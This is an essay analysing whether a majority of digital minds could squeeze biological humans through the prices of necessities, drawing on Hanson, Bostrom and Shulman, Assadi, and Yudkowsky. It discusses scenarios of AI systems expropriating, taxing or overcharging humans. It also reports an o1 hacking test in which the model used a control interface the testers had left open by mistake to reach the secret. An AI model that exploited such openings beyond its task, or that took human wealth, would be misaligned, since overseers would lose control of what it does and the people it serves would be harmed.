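# Would a digital majority squeeze biological humans through the prices of food, energy and land?

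## The question, and three ways a necessity can become unaffordable

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computers. It may be an artificial intelligence or an emulation, which is made by copying the structure of a particular human brain. Economists and philosophers have asked for some decades what would become of biological humans in a digital majority, a population of digital minds far larger than the human one. Much of that writing concerns violence, theft or votes. A narrower question is whether ordinary prices might ruin humans even if nobody robbed them. Humans would still depend on necessities, the goods a biological human cannot live without: food, water, energy and somewhere to live. They would have to buy these in markets where digital minds do most of the buying and selling.

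### Why digital minds might come to outnumber people

Definitions of a digital mind vary. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), a survey of 67 experts, counted only computer systems capable of subjective experience. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) used outward traits such as consistent goals, a stable personality and the ability to learn. The difference hardly matters for prices, because a system that earns and spends money can bid for electricity whether or not it feels anything.

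The case for a digital majority rests on copying. A human worker takes some twenty years to raise and train. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) that a copied mind needs neither upbringing nor schooling, so the number of digital minds could grow as fast as factories turn out new brains and bodies, provided someone pays the factories. Shulman and Bostrom argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) that making more hardware is profitable as long as a digital mind's output covers the cost of its hardware, so the population can grow exponentially until something else runs short.

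Forecasts of the number of digital minds are imprecise. Shiller thinks there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with a 95% range that spans several orders of magnitude. Billions would roughly match the human population, which is still short of a digital majority. The median respondent to Caviola and Saad's survey gave a 50% chance that digital minds will exist by 2050. Asked to suppose that the first one arrives by 2040, respondents expected digital minds to have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years of that arrival. Capacity for welfare measures how well or badly their lives could go, and it may not be proportional to the number of minds. The survey also probably over-represents people who already took the subject seriously. A digital majority is best treated as an assumption with a believable mechanism behind it.

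Prices also depend more on spending than on headcount. A billion digital minds with no money would affect the price of wheat less than a million rich ones would.

### Why people would live on what they own

Copying digital minds also increases the supply of workers. Hanson told Gizmodo that once computers for emulations can be made quickly, the wage for each job must fall to the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus each copy's share of the training cost, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the job. That wage could be far below what a human needs to survive.

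Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* reaches a similar place by a textbook route. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means in that essay a technology that can replace human workers in every task. Write the output of an economy as

Y = A × L^a × K^b

where L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, A is the level of technology, and a and b are positive numbers that add up to at most 1. In a competitive market the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which is a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b. Because a is below 1, the exponent on L is negative, and extra labour lowers the wage if nothing else changes. With a at 0.6, a hundredfold increase in labour would cut the wage to about 16% of its old level.

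Machines would also build factories and invent things, and Epoch AI's essay allows that wages might rise for many years as a result. It is pessimistic about the long run because investment cannot expand land and energy without limit, and because invention has physical limits. The essay's guess is a 1 in 3 chance that human wages fall below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

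Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about wages, but not about their share of income. In that model, human work always has some value because it saves computing power that the economy can use elsewhere. If computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs, total wages never fall below their level before AGI, but they shrink as a share of income. Restrepo cites an estimate that computing could eventually reach 10^54 operations a second. Eight billion human brains, at the top of the range Restrepo quotes, come to about 10^28, or one part in 10^26. Nearly all income would go to the owners of computers. Restrepo adds that the guarantee on wages breaks down if people must compete with the machine economy for some other finite input. People are in that position because they need food.

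It therefore seems prudent to leave out wages and ask whether people could live on their other income. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, owners of capital would become very wealthy in such a world, while people without capital would depend on charity or redistribution. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive calls humans in this position "pure rentiers", people who live on income from property. Hanson describes an emulation economy in which humans are a small property-owning minority, and he hopes they would be something like retirees. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2016), thinks the argument behind that hope is much weaker than it looks.

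Public transfers would be an unreliable support for humans. Shulman and Bostrom consider a basic income paid equally to every mind, human or digital. If digital minds multiply quickly and share in it, the payment has to fall towards what a digital mind needs to subsist, which is too little to keep a human alive. A digital majority with votes would also control taxes and property law.

Guive argues that AI systems would have reason to leave human property alone, because seizing it would weaken the property rights they relied on themselves. Even if that is right, a person can keep all their land and shares and still be unable to afford food.

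### Cost, markup and the survival condition

The price of one unit of a necessity has two parts:

p = c + m

Here c is what it costs the seller to supply one more unit, and m is the markup, whatever the seller charges above c. The cost c includes wages, machinery and fuel, as well as scarcity cost, which reflects what other buyers would pay for the same land, energy or material. For example, a farmer who rents a field must pay at least as much as the next-best tenant would, and a farmer who owns the field also bears this cost, because growing food there means giving up that rent.

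Let y be a person's yearly income from assets and transfers, and let q be the number of units the person needs in a year. The person survives only while

y ≥ p × q

With several necessities, the right-hand side is the sum of each one's price times its quantity. Savings can cover a gap for a while, but selling assets to buy food reduces next year's y.

The condition assumes that q units are for sale. A household whose income and needs stay the same can lose the ability to buy what it needs in three ways. Sellers can raise m (the markup route), rival buyers can raise c by bidding for the same inputs (the cost route), or sellers can stop supplying (the supply route).

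An invented household illustrates the difference. It owns $500,000 in assets that return 3%, or $15,000, a year, and it receives $5,000 in transfers, so y is $20,000. Water, energy and housing cost it $10,000, which leaves $10,000 for food. The household needs 1,000 meals a year, so it fails if a meal costs more than $10.

| | Cost per meal (c) | Markup (m) | Price (p) | Meals on sale | Spending on all necessities | Outcome |
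|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $5 | $1 | $6 | 1,000 | $16,000 | $4,000 to spare |
| Markup route | $5 | $6 | $11 | 1,000 | $21,000 | $1,000 short |
| Cost route | $10 | $1 | $11 | 1,000 | $21,000 | $1,000 short |
| Supply route | $5 | $1 | $6 | 700 | $14,200 | 300 meals short, $5,800 unspent |

Under **markup**, sellers charge more for the same meal. This is extraction when they do it to move wealth from humans to themselves. Extraction requires some power over price, which a sole seller has and a group of sellers can gain by acting together. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) lists illegal price-fixing among the things that better coordination technology could make easier.

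If a greedy seller had only this household to serve, the most profitable price would be $10, which takes every spare dollar but leaves the buyer alive. At a higher price the household would buy nothing. But sellers often set one price for many customers. Suppose there are ten households, of which one can pay at most $10 a meal and nine can pay $11. At $10 the seller earns a markup of $5 from each of the ten, or $50 for every round of meals. At $11 it earns $6 from each of nine, or $54, so it charges $11 and the poorest household can't buy a meal.

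Not every markup is extraction. A seller with large costs that do not vary with output, such as a factory lease, has to charge more than c to recover them. Hanson argued in 1994 that the labour of emulated workers might likewise sell for well above the cost of one more copy, to recover the cost of the original training.

**Cost.** In the cost route, the household faces the same $11 price and the same shortfall, but no seller has raised a markup. Suppose an acre yields 2,000 meals a year and rents for $2,000, so land accounts for $1 of the cost of each meal. A computing firm then offers $12,000 for the acre. The farmer must match the offer or leave, so land now accounts for $6 of each meal, and c rises from $5 to $10. Epoch AI's essay describes the same outcome on a larger scale, with a big enough population of AGIs pushing up the price of land and making food expensive to grow. The roboticist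 Hans Moravec had predicted something similar. The table holds the household's other bills fixed, but a rise in scarcity cost would probably increase them too, because housing stands on land and water pumps run on electricity.

Digital buyers might be able to bid high because they could get so much out of what they buy. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a case in which the energy that keeps one human alive for a month would run ten digital minds for a year, providing 120 months of digital life and possibly of paid work.

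Owning land can help offset higher food prices. If the household owned the half-acre that grows its 1,000 meals, its rental income would rise by $5,000, exactly the increase in its food bill. Restrepo notes that people own land and other scarce inputs as well as their labour, and that in the model the total income from everything except computing still rises. But that total can rise even when a household with no land can no longer afford food.

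**Supply.** The last row of the table differs from the others because the household goes hungry even though it has money in the bank. Meals for humans may need a plant that costs $1,000,000 a year to keep open. At a markup of $1 per meal, the plant must sell a million meals a year, enough for a thousand such households. If some of those households move away or die, the plant loses money and closes. It also closes if its owner can earn more by filling the building with servers. The remaining customers might keep it open by paying more, which would raise m, or buy from a plant further away, which would raise c. The supply route covers only the cases where neither happens.

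Only the markup route requires anyone to squeeze humans deliberately, while the other two can result from buyers and sellers pursuing other goals.

### The arguments and the replies

One of two arguments that humans would be safe, the share argument, is that human wealth would be too small a fraction of the total for anyone to bother taking it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that 0.01% of resources might keep humanity very well off. A digital population that held the other 99.99% would become only about 0.01% richer by taking humanity's share.

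The competition argument is that rival digital sellers would keep the prices of necessities near cost. If one seller charges $11 for a meal that costs $5 to produce, another can profit by charging $10, and cheap copying of digital workers should make the rival firm easy to staff.

Both arguments concern the markup route. The share argument is about the motive for extraction, and the competition argument is about the power to carry it out.

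Critics have three replies. The first, cumulative drain, is that a loss that is small in each period can be ruinous over many. Bostrom and Shulman warn that upheavals at digital speed could come too often for a human to outlast them all. This reply responds to the share argument on the markup route, though a slow rise in cost would compound in the same way. The second, indifference, concerns the supply route and holds that sellers who don't care about humans either way may have no wish to harm them but also see no reason to keep serving them. The third, shared land and energy, concerns the cost route and holds that machines and people would bid for the same fields and power, so a household might be unable to afford a meal even if it were sold exactly at cost (m = 0).

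## Hanson's emulation economy: humans as a property-owning minority

Robin Hanson's picture of a digital majority starts with a contract lawyer in his 1994 essay who already exists as an emulation. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. Hanson supposes that she is indifferent to having a double, so she agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which depends mainly on whether a lawyer's wage will cover some minimum standard of living. The copy needs no savings, because it can borrow the price of its computer brain and body and repay the lender out of its earnings. The same reasoning applies to each further copy, so she keeps agreeing until the wage for contract law has fallen to the least she would accept. By then there are more contract lawyers than ever, a large fraction of them are copies of her, and many of the original lawyers have lost their jobs.

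In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson, who calls emulations "ems", extended this to a whole economy. Once emulations of about 1,000 different people compete for jobs, he expects almost all wages to settle within a factor of four of the cost of renting and supplying the hardware. He expects the economy to double in size every few weeks. The era might last only a year or two, but Hanson told MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy that emulations would typically run at 1,000 times human speed, so one calendar year would feel to them like a thousand.

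### How owners could grow rich while wages fall

If humans own the firms that lend money to build copies, they can grow richer even as the lawyer's wage falls. Suppose, with invented figures, that a copy costs $10,000 to build and $1,000 a year to run. When 1,000 copies are at work and the wage is $3,000, each can pay its lender $2,000 a year, or $2 million in all. That return leads lenders to fund more copies. By the time a million are at work, the wage has dropped to $1,500 and each copy pays only $500, but the total has risen to $500 million. Hanson concluded that an ordinary person "could stop working, yet get richer and richer".

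Hanson said this depends on lenders having legal ways to make copies repay, such as refusing credit to any emulation whose other copies have defaulted on purpose. People also need to own a little of everything, including the lending firms, but most have only a salary and perhaps a house. He suggested letting them trade a fraction of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. He admitted that many might not bother and would later demand that politicians fix their mistake.

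Mechanize's *Life after work* makes a similar case for an economy run by AI systems, predicting that people will be far wealthier than today despite low wages. Like Hanson's claim, this is about humans as a group. Mechanize sells training environments to AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

### A large prize that becomes a small one

In Hanson's scenario, humans at first own more than the tiny fraction of the total that the share argument assumes. Hanson notes in the book's chapter on humans that they originally owned everything from which the emulation economy arose. In an exchange with Bryan Caplan at Econlib, he wrote that humans "could for a while own most of the em world". Caplan thought it silly to call such people marginalized, and asked whether anyone feels bad for the majority shareholders of General Motors because they don't assemble the cars.

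Yet the 1994 essay advised readers who did not want to become highly copied emulations to get used to "leaving a rich but marginalized lineage", with a declining share of both wealth and population. These descriptions are consistent if they apply to different dates. For illustration, the table below uses a doubling time of one month for total wealth and two months for human wealth. The last column shows how much richer digital minds would become if they took everything humans had without destroying anything.

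| Month | Total wealth (start = 1) | Human wealth (start = 1) | Human share | Gain to digital minds from taking it all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% | – |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 6 | 64 | 8 | 12.5% | 14% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 64 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 24 | 16.8 million | 4,096 | 0.02% | 0.02% |

After two years, humans are about four thousand times richer than they were but own almost nothing compared with digital minds, who would therefore gain little by taking human wealth. In the first six months, however, they could still have gained 14% or more. Those six months would feel like 500 years to an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed. The human share would not fall to 0.01%, the figure Shulman and Bostrom used, until about month 27, when Hanson's era might already be over. Slower growth would delay all these dates. Humans therefore need some other protection while their share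 of wealth is still large.

Human wealth might grow more slowly than total wealth even if humans start out owning most of the capital. In an essay on whether capital ownership would keep humans in charge of an AI economy, Beren Millidge compares them to Europe's landed aristocracy, who became minor players at best within 100 to 200 years of the Industrial Revolution, in many countries without any violence. The aristocrats had seemed well placed to own the new economy, because they owned most of the capital and controlled politics beforehand, and the new factories, canals and railways needed huge investments.

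Part of Millidge's explanation is that the best returns came from new kinds of capital. Landowners could in principle have sold land and bought shares in every new industry, but most of the growth went to young firms that outsiders had trouble investing in. Many of those firms started with one small loan and then paid for their own expansion. Start-ups are still hard for outsiders to invest in, and an index fund of large companies doesn't include them. This is a problem for Hanson's advice to diversify, because the public may not be able to buy the assets that matter most.

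A medieval landlord knew roughly what a field would yield and could set a rent that took nearly all the surplus. Nineteenth-century landlords could not do this to industrialists, because they did not know what a site was worth to the business. The industrialists did know, and they kept the difference between that value and the rent. Millidge expects humans who finance AI firms to be in the same position as the nineteenth-century landlords.

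Millidge then treats the loss as a geometric series. If incumbents lose a fraction l of the value to newcomers in each economic generation, their share after n generations is

share = (1 − l)^n

With l at 1%, the share halves in 69 generations. Millidge thinks incumbents today capture less than half of new value, and with l at 50% their share would drop to about 0.1% in ten generations. The formula assumes that each generation's new capital far exceeds the old. If capital only doubled each generation, old holdings would make up half the stock, and the share would shrink more slowly. It would still shrink as long as newcomers kept what they gained.

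Capital also tends to move the opposite way, towards heirs and away from entrepreneurs, as long as large funds earn higher returns than small ones. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, cites the economist Thomas Piketty's evidence that the largest American university endowments earned outsized returns between 1980 and 2010, and that returns rose with the size of the fund. Large funds can hire better managers and reach investments that others can't. Some human fortunes may well survive this way, but a household with $500,000 lacks an endowment's advantages and would lose out under both tendencies.

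Millidge does not predict poverty. Humans might live far better than today while their share shrinks towards zero, which is much what Hanson expects.

### Why a majority might not rob its rentiers

In 1994 Hanson answered the fear of an uprising by comparing it to short people revolting tonight and killing all the tall people. Plenty of groups could rob another group if they acted together, he argued, but they rarely do. Short people hold back because they know that blond people might be next, they can't tell where it would end, and some of their best friends are tall.

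The later book applies this to retirees. Workers could take everything that pensioners own, but they would endanger the legal, financial and political systems they rely on too, and many have retired parents or friends. Emulations also expect to retire, though they don't expect to become human. Hanson thinks that a mind loses its flexibility after a few centuries of experience and can't compete with younger ones. A retired emulation living slowly on its savings would be vulnerable in much the same way as a human. In *Retiring Humans*, Hanson describes a talk he gave to about 70 retired people. Many of them still thought that only empathy kept the young from killing them and taking their belongings, and he found it hard to interest them in the economic reasons.

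A reader replied to that post that robots would have a clear characteristic to coordinate around, which no large group has today. This seems right. Height varies by degrees, so short people should fear a campaign against tall people because it has no natural stopping point. But the line between emulations and biological humans is clear, so an emulation might be quite sure that a campaign against biological humans would never reach it. It could be less sure that a campaign against the unproductive would spare it in old age.

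Hanson observed in 1994 that violence is more common between groups that live apart, and so advised against banishing uploads to space or the seas, taxing them especially heavily or treating them as property. In his 2016 scenario the groups drift apart anyway, which by his own reasoning would make violence more likely. Emulations crowd into a few hot, dense cities, work mostly in virtual reality and live through years while a human lives through days, so few friendships with humans would survive. The book says emulations would feel gratitude towards humans but not respect. Caplan adds that even a small risk of emulations seizing human property in each of their generations would soon add up.

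Guive Assadi, who works at Mechanize, makes a case for AIs respecting human property that doesn't depend on their being friendly to humans. It concerns AI systems with lasting goals and the legal right to own property, earn wages and make contracts. Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't take Alaska's wealth, roughly $1 trillion, when they have the votes to change the constitution and could easily win a war. Assadi's answer is that if they did, owners everywhere would wonder whether they were next, and would stop working and investing.

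The historical example is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921 that took over industry and requisitioned crops. In Filan's interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi says industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Those figures don't isolate the effect of expropriation, because Russia was also fighting a civil war after a ruinous world war. The people who lost their property also ran the farms and factories.

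Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, raised the second problem. Humans who live on investments produce nothing, so AI systems could rob only the owners who don't work and leave every producer's incentives intact. Assadi replied that AI systems will become obsolete too. A system that is useful today may be idle in a few years with only its savings, so it would be foolish to help set a precedent for taking everything from the idle.

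Filan imagined a case in which systems so good that nothing would ever replace them did 60% of the work and weaker systems did the other 40%. Assadi thought the weaker systems might strike, or at least demand higher wages, if they saw humans robbed. Filan countered that the stronger systems could seize the weaker ones' computers and run copies of themselves there, an option that a human conqueror lacks. Assadi answered that computers are easier to destroy than land, so the weaker systems could destroy theirs before losing them. Neither claimed to know how secure computers would be by then.

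Filan also suggested that if fear of setting a bad example restrained the strong, people worried about future AI would have stopped eating animals such as pigs, and mostly they haven't. Assadi said that animals don't follow any such rule among themselves, and that most people have never considered having successors, whereas AI systems could hardly avoid considering theirs.

Filan's most damaging point may be that if each AI system has a 0.5% chance of taking some human property, the first to do it gives the others less reason to hold back. Assadi found this somewhat concerning and hoped that AI systems would police each other. Assadi's estimate of the risk of something like extinction or slavery was 5 to 10% with property rights for AI systems, and perhaps twice that without them. Much of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that one system, or one tightly coordinated group, quickly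 outgrows the rest of the economy and no longer needs anybody's confidence.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma between humans and advanced AI systems. In an illustration with invented payoffs, each side gets 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and its victim gets 0. Attacking gives a higher payoff whatever the other side does, so both attack and get 1. Trade adds a gain g to each side's payoff when both keep the peace. If g is above 2, a side that expects peace does better by keeping it, because 3 + g is more than 5. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so with these numbers trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it.

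Salib and Goldstein would produce those gains by giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. Neither side could enforce a contract not to destroy the other, because the destroyed side could not sue. But courts can enforce billions of small exchanges, such as computing power for medicines, and an attacker would lose the future value of those exchanges.

The size of g depends on humans having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think they could for a long time, even if AI systems are better at every task, because the AI systems' time may be too valuable to spend on some tasks. In Restrepo's model, human work also keeps some value but becomes a vanishing fraction of income. Hanson's humans can't earn wages at all. They do supply capital, but capital, unlike labour, stays just as productive after its owner dies. The argument for pure rentiers therefore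 rests on Assadi's point about everybody else's confidence.

### What property rights leave open

All these arguments support the view that humans would keep legal title to their houses, shares and bank deposits. These assets produce the income y in the survival condition, y ≥ p × q, but the arguments don't address the price p.

Assadi's essay gives the example of a man who sells ice cream on the beach. He has nothing like Amazon's lawyers, software or organisation, yet Amazon does not take his cart. But if Amazon wanted the spot where he stands, it could offer the beach's owner ten times the rent. The man would then lose his living even though he still owned his cart, and onlookers would have no new reason to worry about the safety of their own property. If anything, a rule that let him stay at the old rent would interfere with the beach owner's property.

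In the table of growth rates, human wealth has risen 64-fold by month 12 and total wealth 4,096-fold. If farmland rent rose in line with total wealth, it would become 64 times as expensive relative to human wealth. This is the cost route, and it could happen even if humans kept all their property rights. Rents might not rise that far, since Hanson's emulations leave most of the Earth to humans, at least for a while. Humans would also begin as the landowners. But Hanson lists land rents, along with wars and interest rates, among the outside changes most likely to alter human lives in that era.

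The coalition that defends property titles might not care about food prices. An obsolete AI system living on its savings has the same interest as a human in safe bank accounts and some interest in cheap electricity, but none in cheap food.

Taxes are the other lawful way to move wealth, and a majority with votes would probably find them more useful than prices. A single 10% levy on assets would take $50,000 from the household with $500,000 in assets and $4,000 a year to spare. A seller of meals would need at least twelve and a half years to take that much from the household's spare income. A levy also reaches people who grow their own food, and a government can impose it without controlling any market.

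The fear of being next also deters taxation less than expropriation, because everyone already lives with taxes. Assadi tells of the Mongols' plan to kill the population of conquered China and turn the land into pasture. The nobleman Yelü Chucai persuaded them to let the Chinese carry on and tax them instead. Assadi also considers Thomas Jefferson's policy towards American Indians, a half-forced sale of most of their land, economically rational, though not just. If a large but limited taking can be rational, the argument against total expropriation doesn't rule out taking a large part of a group's property.

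In 1994 Hanson proposed that politicians tax uploads and their copies and compensate people who lost by the change. He noted that, counted per copy, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich. Poor voters in a huge majority seem unlikely to keep such a tax. Hanson's later post *Em Redistribution* describes humans with incomes far above subsistence beside emulations with incomes close to it. Those humans would be an obvious target for any redistribution based on individual income. Hanson added that a system of aid might encourage or even require a human recipient to become an emulation, since emulations are cheaper to support. A commenter on the post wrote that human wealth would consist mainly of investments in the emulation economy. Taxes on those investments could change very quickly.

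Even a tax that applies equally to all landowners could squeeze humans. Suppose a government taxed away the full market rent of all land. If a computing firm were willing to pay $12,000 a year per acre, a household that owned the half-acre where its food grows would owe $6,000 a year. A server company would pay the same rate and could afford it, but owning land would no longer protect the household from higher food prices.

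If digital minds can own and sell things but cannot vote to tax humans, prices are their only lawful way to gain human wealth. They might lack the power to tax because a constitution limits taxation, because human assets lie under another government, or because their rights were designed that way. Assadi's list of rights and Salib and Goldstein's package both cover property and contracts but not voting. Millidge expects human political power to outlast human economic power, which would for a time leave digital minds with property but no power to tax humans. Digital sellers could still set the prices humans pay, and a family of copies might limit its numbers to keep its price up.

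A single firm's ordinary lawful way to get more money from humans is to raise prices, whatever the constitution says. It cannot levy taxes, and revenue from a tax on humans would go to the treasury. If the firm sells a million meals a year, raising the price by a dollar would earn it up to $1 million more, and humans' owning only 0.02% of the world doesn't reduce that amount.

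## Yudkowsky's sunlight example: does owning very little protect the owner?

The share argument assumes that the rich don't bother with small sums. Effective accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, often make a similar claim about physical resources. They say the solar system is so big that superintelligent AI wouldn't need Earth and would leave it alone.

Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked that claim in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). Yudkowsky has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone, and his post is about survival, not the price of food. But both topics raise the same question of whether a small stake protects its owner.

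### A gap in the shell

Yudkowsky imagines AI systems building a Dyson shell, a structure around the Sun that catches all its light. They could leave a gap so that Earth stayed lit. Earth's radius R is about 6.4 million metres and its distance d from the Sun is about 150 billion metres, so the fraction of sunlight that Earth intercepts is

πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10^-10

By leaving the gap, the shell's owners would give up about one part in two billion of their income. The post gives the wealth of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, as $170 billion. The same fraction of his wealth is $77, and he doesn't send people that amount just because they ask.

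Yudkowsky calls this a narrow point. Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted, but his wealth alone doesn't make him want to spend it on a stranger. In the same way, an AI that cared about humans wouldn't need a large solar system to keep them alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people use 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that already reaches Earth. (Growing their food takes far more light than that, because crops store very little of what falls on them.)

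Some readers objected that Arnault does give money away. One put his donations at around $100 million, or about 0.1% of his fortune. Another recalled that an earlier version of the argument used Bill Gates and answered this objection by saying that Gates gives to causes he has chosen, which don't include the person asking for $77.

### Selling Arnault a biscuit

Humans might instead pay for their sunlight. Yudkowsky compares this to raising the $77 by selling Arnault an Oreo. Even if Arnault valued an Oreo at more than $77, he wouldn't pay that much, because he could buy one for less elsewhere.

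Optimists often cite comparative advantage, David Ricardo's result that two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two countries that each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

| | Hours to make 10 hotdogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
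| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs, Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs, and Freedonia swaps 30 of its buns for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs. Both countries save time, even though Freedonia is faster at making each product.

This compares trade with leaving each other alone, and ignores the possibility that Freedonia takes Sylvania's land. Trade saves Freedonia one hour, so if farming Sylvania's fields with Freedonian workers would save two, Freedonia does better by taking the fields. Yudkowsky's historical example is the European settlement of America, where Native Americans' labour was not necessarily worth more to the settlers than Native Americans' land.

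Ricardo's result also assumes that the Sylvanians stay alive whatever they earn. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but the work didn't always pay for their hay. Comparative advantage may let people always earn something, but it doesn't guarantee them an income they can live on (y ≥ p × q).

The weaker side does better in an example from AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants*. The paper puts the price of having ants clean a small cafeteria's floor at roughly $5 a day for the whole colony, which is probably cheaper than a human cleaner, and the ants could live well on the pay because they cost so little to keep. Humans would lack this advantage, because they would probably cost far more to keep than digital workers.

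### When a small prize is worth taking

Whether anyone would bother to squeeze humans depends on what they would gain and what it would cost them. Let s be the human share of total wealth, W total wealth, f the fraction of human wealth that a squeeze could obtain, and C the cost of the effort, the enforcement and any retaliation. Extraction pays when

s × W × f > C

The product s × W is the total wealth humans own. If everyone else gets richer while human wealth stays the same, s falls and W rises by the same factor, so the left-hand side doesn't change.

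For prices, it makes sense to use yearly spending instead of wealth. Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026* uses International Monetary Fund projections to put the world economy at $123.6 trillion. We can round that to $120 trillion and assume that humans spend $15 trillion a year on necessities, or a little under $1,900 each, and that the economy then grows 10,000-fold while human spending stays the same.

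| | Today | After 10,000-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| World economy, per year | $120 trillion | $1.2 million trillion |
| Human spending on necessities | $15 trillion | $15 trillion |
| Human share | 12.5% | 0.00125% |
| Gain from a squeeze with f = 10% | $1.5 trillion | $1.5 trillion |

A firm that captured a thousandth of the $1.5 trillion gain would earn $1.5 billion a year, as it would today. Digital minds as a group would hardly notice the full gain, about a millionth of the later economy, but the group doesn't set prices. Sellers have charged high prices for telephone calls from American jails, although the inmates own very little.

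Also, only one firm has to try. Yudkowsky says not everyone will pick up $20 from the street, but somebody will try to pick up a billion dollars if a market quirk makes it available.

Yudkowsky expects AI systems to be especially persistent. He cites a hacking test of o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024. The program o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a control interface the testers had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the program with a command that printed the secret o1 was meant to steal. Yudkowsky argues that training a model on hard problems rewards such persistence, and that companies will keep training models this way because persistent models are more profitable.

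One reader gave KataGo, a very strong Go program, as an example of a program that eases off. It sometimes passes when it judges that it will win whether or not it makes another move. Researchers built an opponent that exploits these passes to beat it through a quirk of the scoring rules. But a program that aims only to win gains nothing from a larger margin, while a firm that maximises profit gains from every extra dollar. KataGo is therefore a better model for a seller with a fixed target, such as a charity that needs to cover its costs.

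### What could make extraction dearer in a richer world

The share argument would work if C grew along with W, which could happen, for example, through the price of labour. Suppose a squeeze takes ten million hours of digital work on pricing, sales and legal defence. At $50 an hour, it costs $500 million, which is trivial beside a gain of $1.5 trillion. Now suppose the economy grows 10,000-fold in one of two ways.

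If each worker has become 10,000 times as productive and wages have kept pace, an hour of work costs $500,000. The squeeze then costs $5 trillion and loses money, so digital minds would earn more from other work, much as the share argument supposes.

If there are instead 10,000 times as many workers, each producing and earning as much as a worker did before, the squeeze still costs $500 million. It would cost less if wages fell towards subsistence, as Hanson expects. Since cheap copying is the main reason to expect a digital majority, this kind of growth seems at least as likely as the first. Actual growth would probably mix the two, so C would rise more slowly than W.

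A commenter under Yudkowsky's post expects AI systems of very different abilities to work side by side, because cleverer models cost more to run and nobody will pay for more intelligence than a task needs. The commenter finds this reassuring, since such a varied population would have trouble uniting against humans. But if the commenter is right, a cheap model just good enough at pricing could squeeze a small market, and a superintelligence wouldn't have to spend time on it.

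Retaliation is another cost that could grow with W. Suppose that a seizure of human property set off the panic among owners that Guive Assadi predicts, and that this destroyed a fraction δ of the whole economy. Then C = δ × W, and the test becomes

s × W × f > δ × W, or s × f > δ

Now W cancels, and the human share does matter. With s at 0.00125%, stealing everything humans spend on necessities (f = 1) would still make the digital economy poorer if the panic reduced its output by more than 0.00125%. So the share argument does apply to open robbery, because the less humans own, the smaller the panic needed to make robbing them a net loss.

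This protection has a gap, because the thief keeps the whole gain but shares the damage with everyone else. A thief who owned a millionth of the economy would bear about a millionth of the loss. The deterrent would therefore work only if the other owners punished the thief, which they would have good reason to do.

They would have much less reason to punish a seller for raising the price of bread, which doesn't threaten anybody's property. Raising prices would also do much less harm to a seller's reputation than violence would. One reader asked whether Arnault would kill his mother for $77 if other billionaires would hear about it. Presumably he wouldn't, if only because they would be wary of dealing with him afterwards. But they might not mind if he raised the price of his handbags.

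The commenter who expects varied AI systems adds that an easy target isn't always worth attacking. The United States could easily occupy Costa Rica, but the occupation would cost more than it brought in. Other readers replied that a superintelligence with advanced nanotechnology could kill humans using almost no resources. Raising prices requires no such technology and costs a seller almost nothing, so long as no rival undercuts it and no regulator objects.

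A government could try to make C grow by fining sellers a percentage of their total revenue if they overcharged humans. Such a fine might deter a conglomerate that sold mainly to digital minds, because its revenue would have grown with the economy. It would do less to deter a firm that sold only to humans, whose revenue would have stayed the same.

### Declining to give and taking

Arnault neither gives people $77 nor takes it from them, because such a small sum is little reason to do anything. Small sums therefore tend to stay with whoever already has them, so the result of Yudkowsky's example depends on who owns the sunlight at the start.

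In Yudkowsky's post, the AI systems control all the sunlight, and Earth stays lit only if they make a gift of it. If humans owned the light that falls on Earth, the AI systems would have to buy it or take it. Because that light is only 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's output, they would have reason to leave it alone, provided that taking it had some drawback for them. Building a shell around the Sun with a gap for Earth might even be cheaper than a long legal fight.

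Humans might not count as the owners of the sunlight. A farmer's title to a field may not include a right to the light that reaches it, and a shell close to the Sun would darken the field without anyone setting foot on it. Another reader suggested a case between giving and taking, in which you founded a company that made $77 a year. Arnault took it over against your will and built it up until it made $170 billion a year, and you ask him for a pension of $77 a year so that you don't starve. The reader thought that the real Arnault would agree, though a superintelligence might not.

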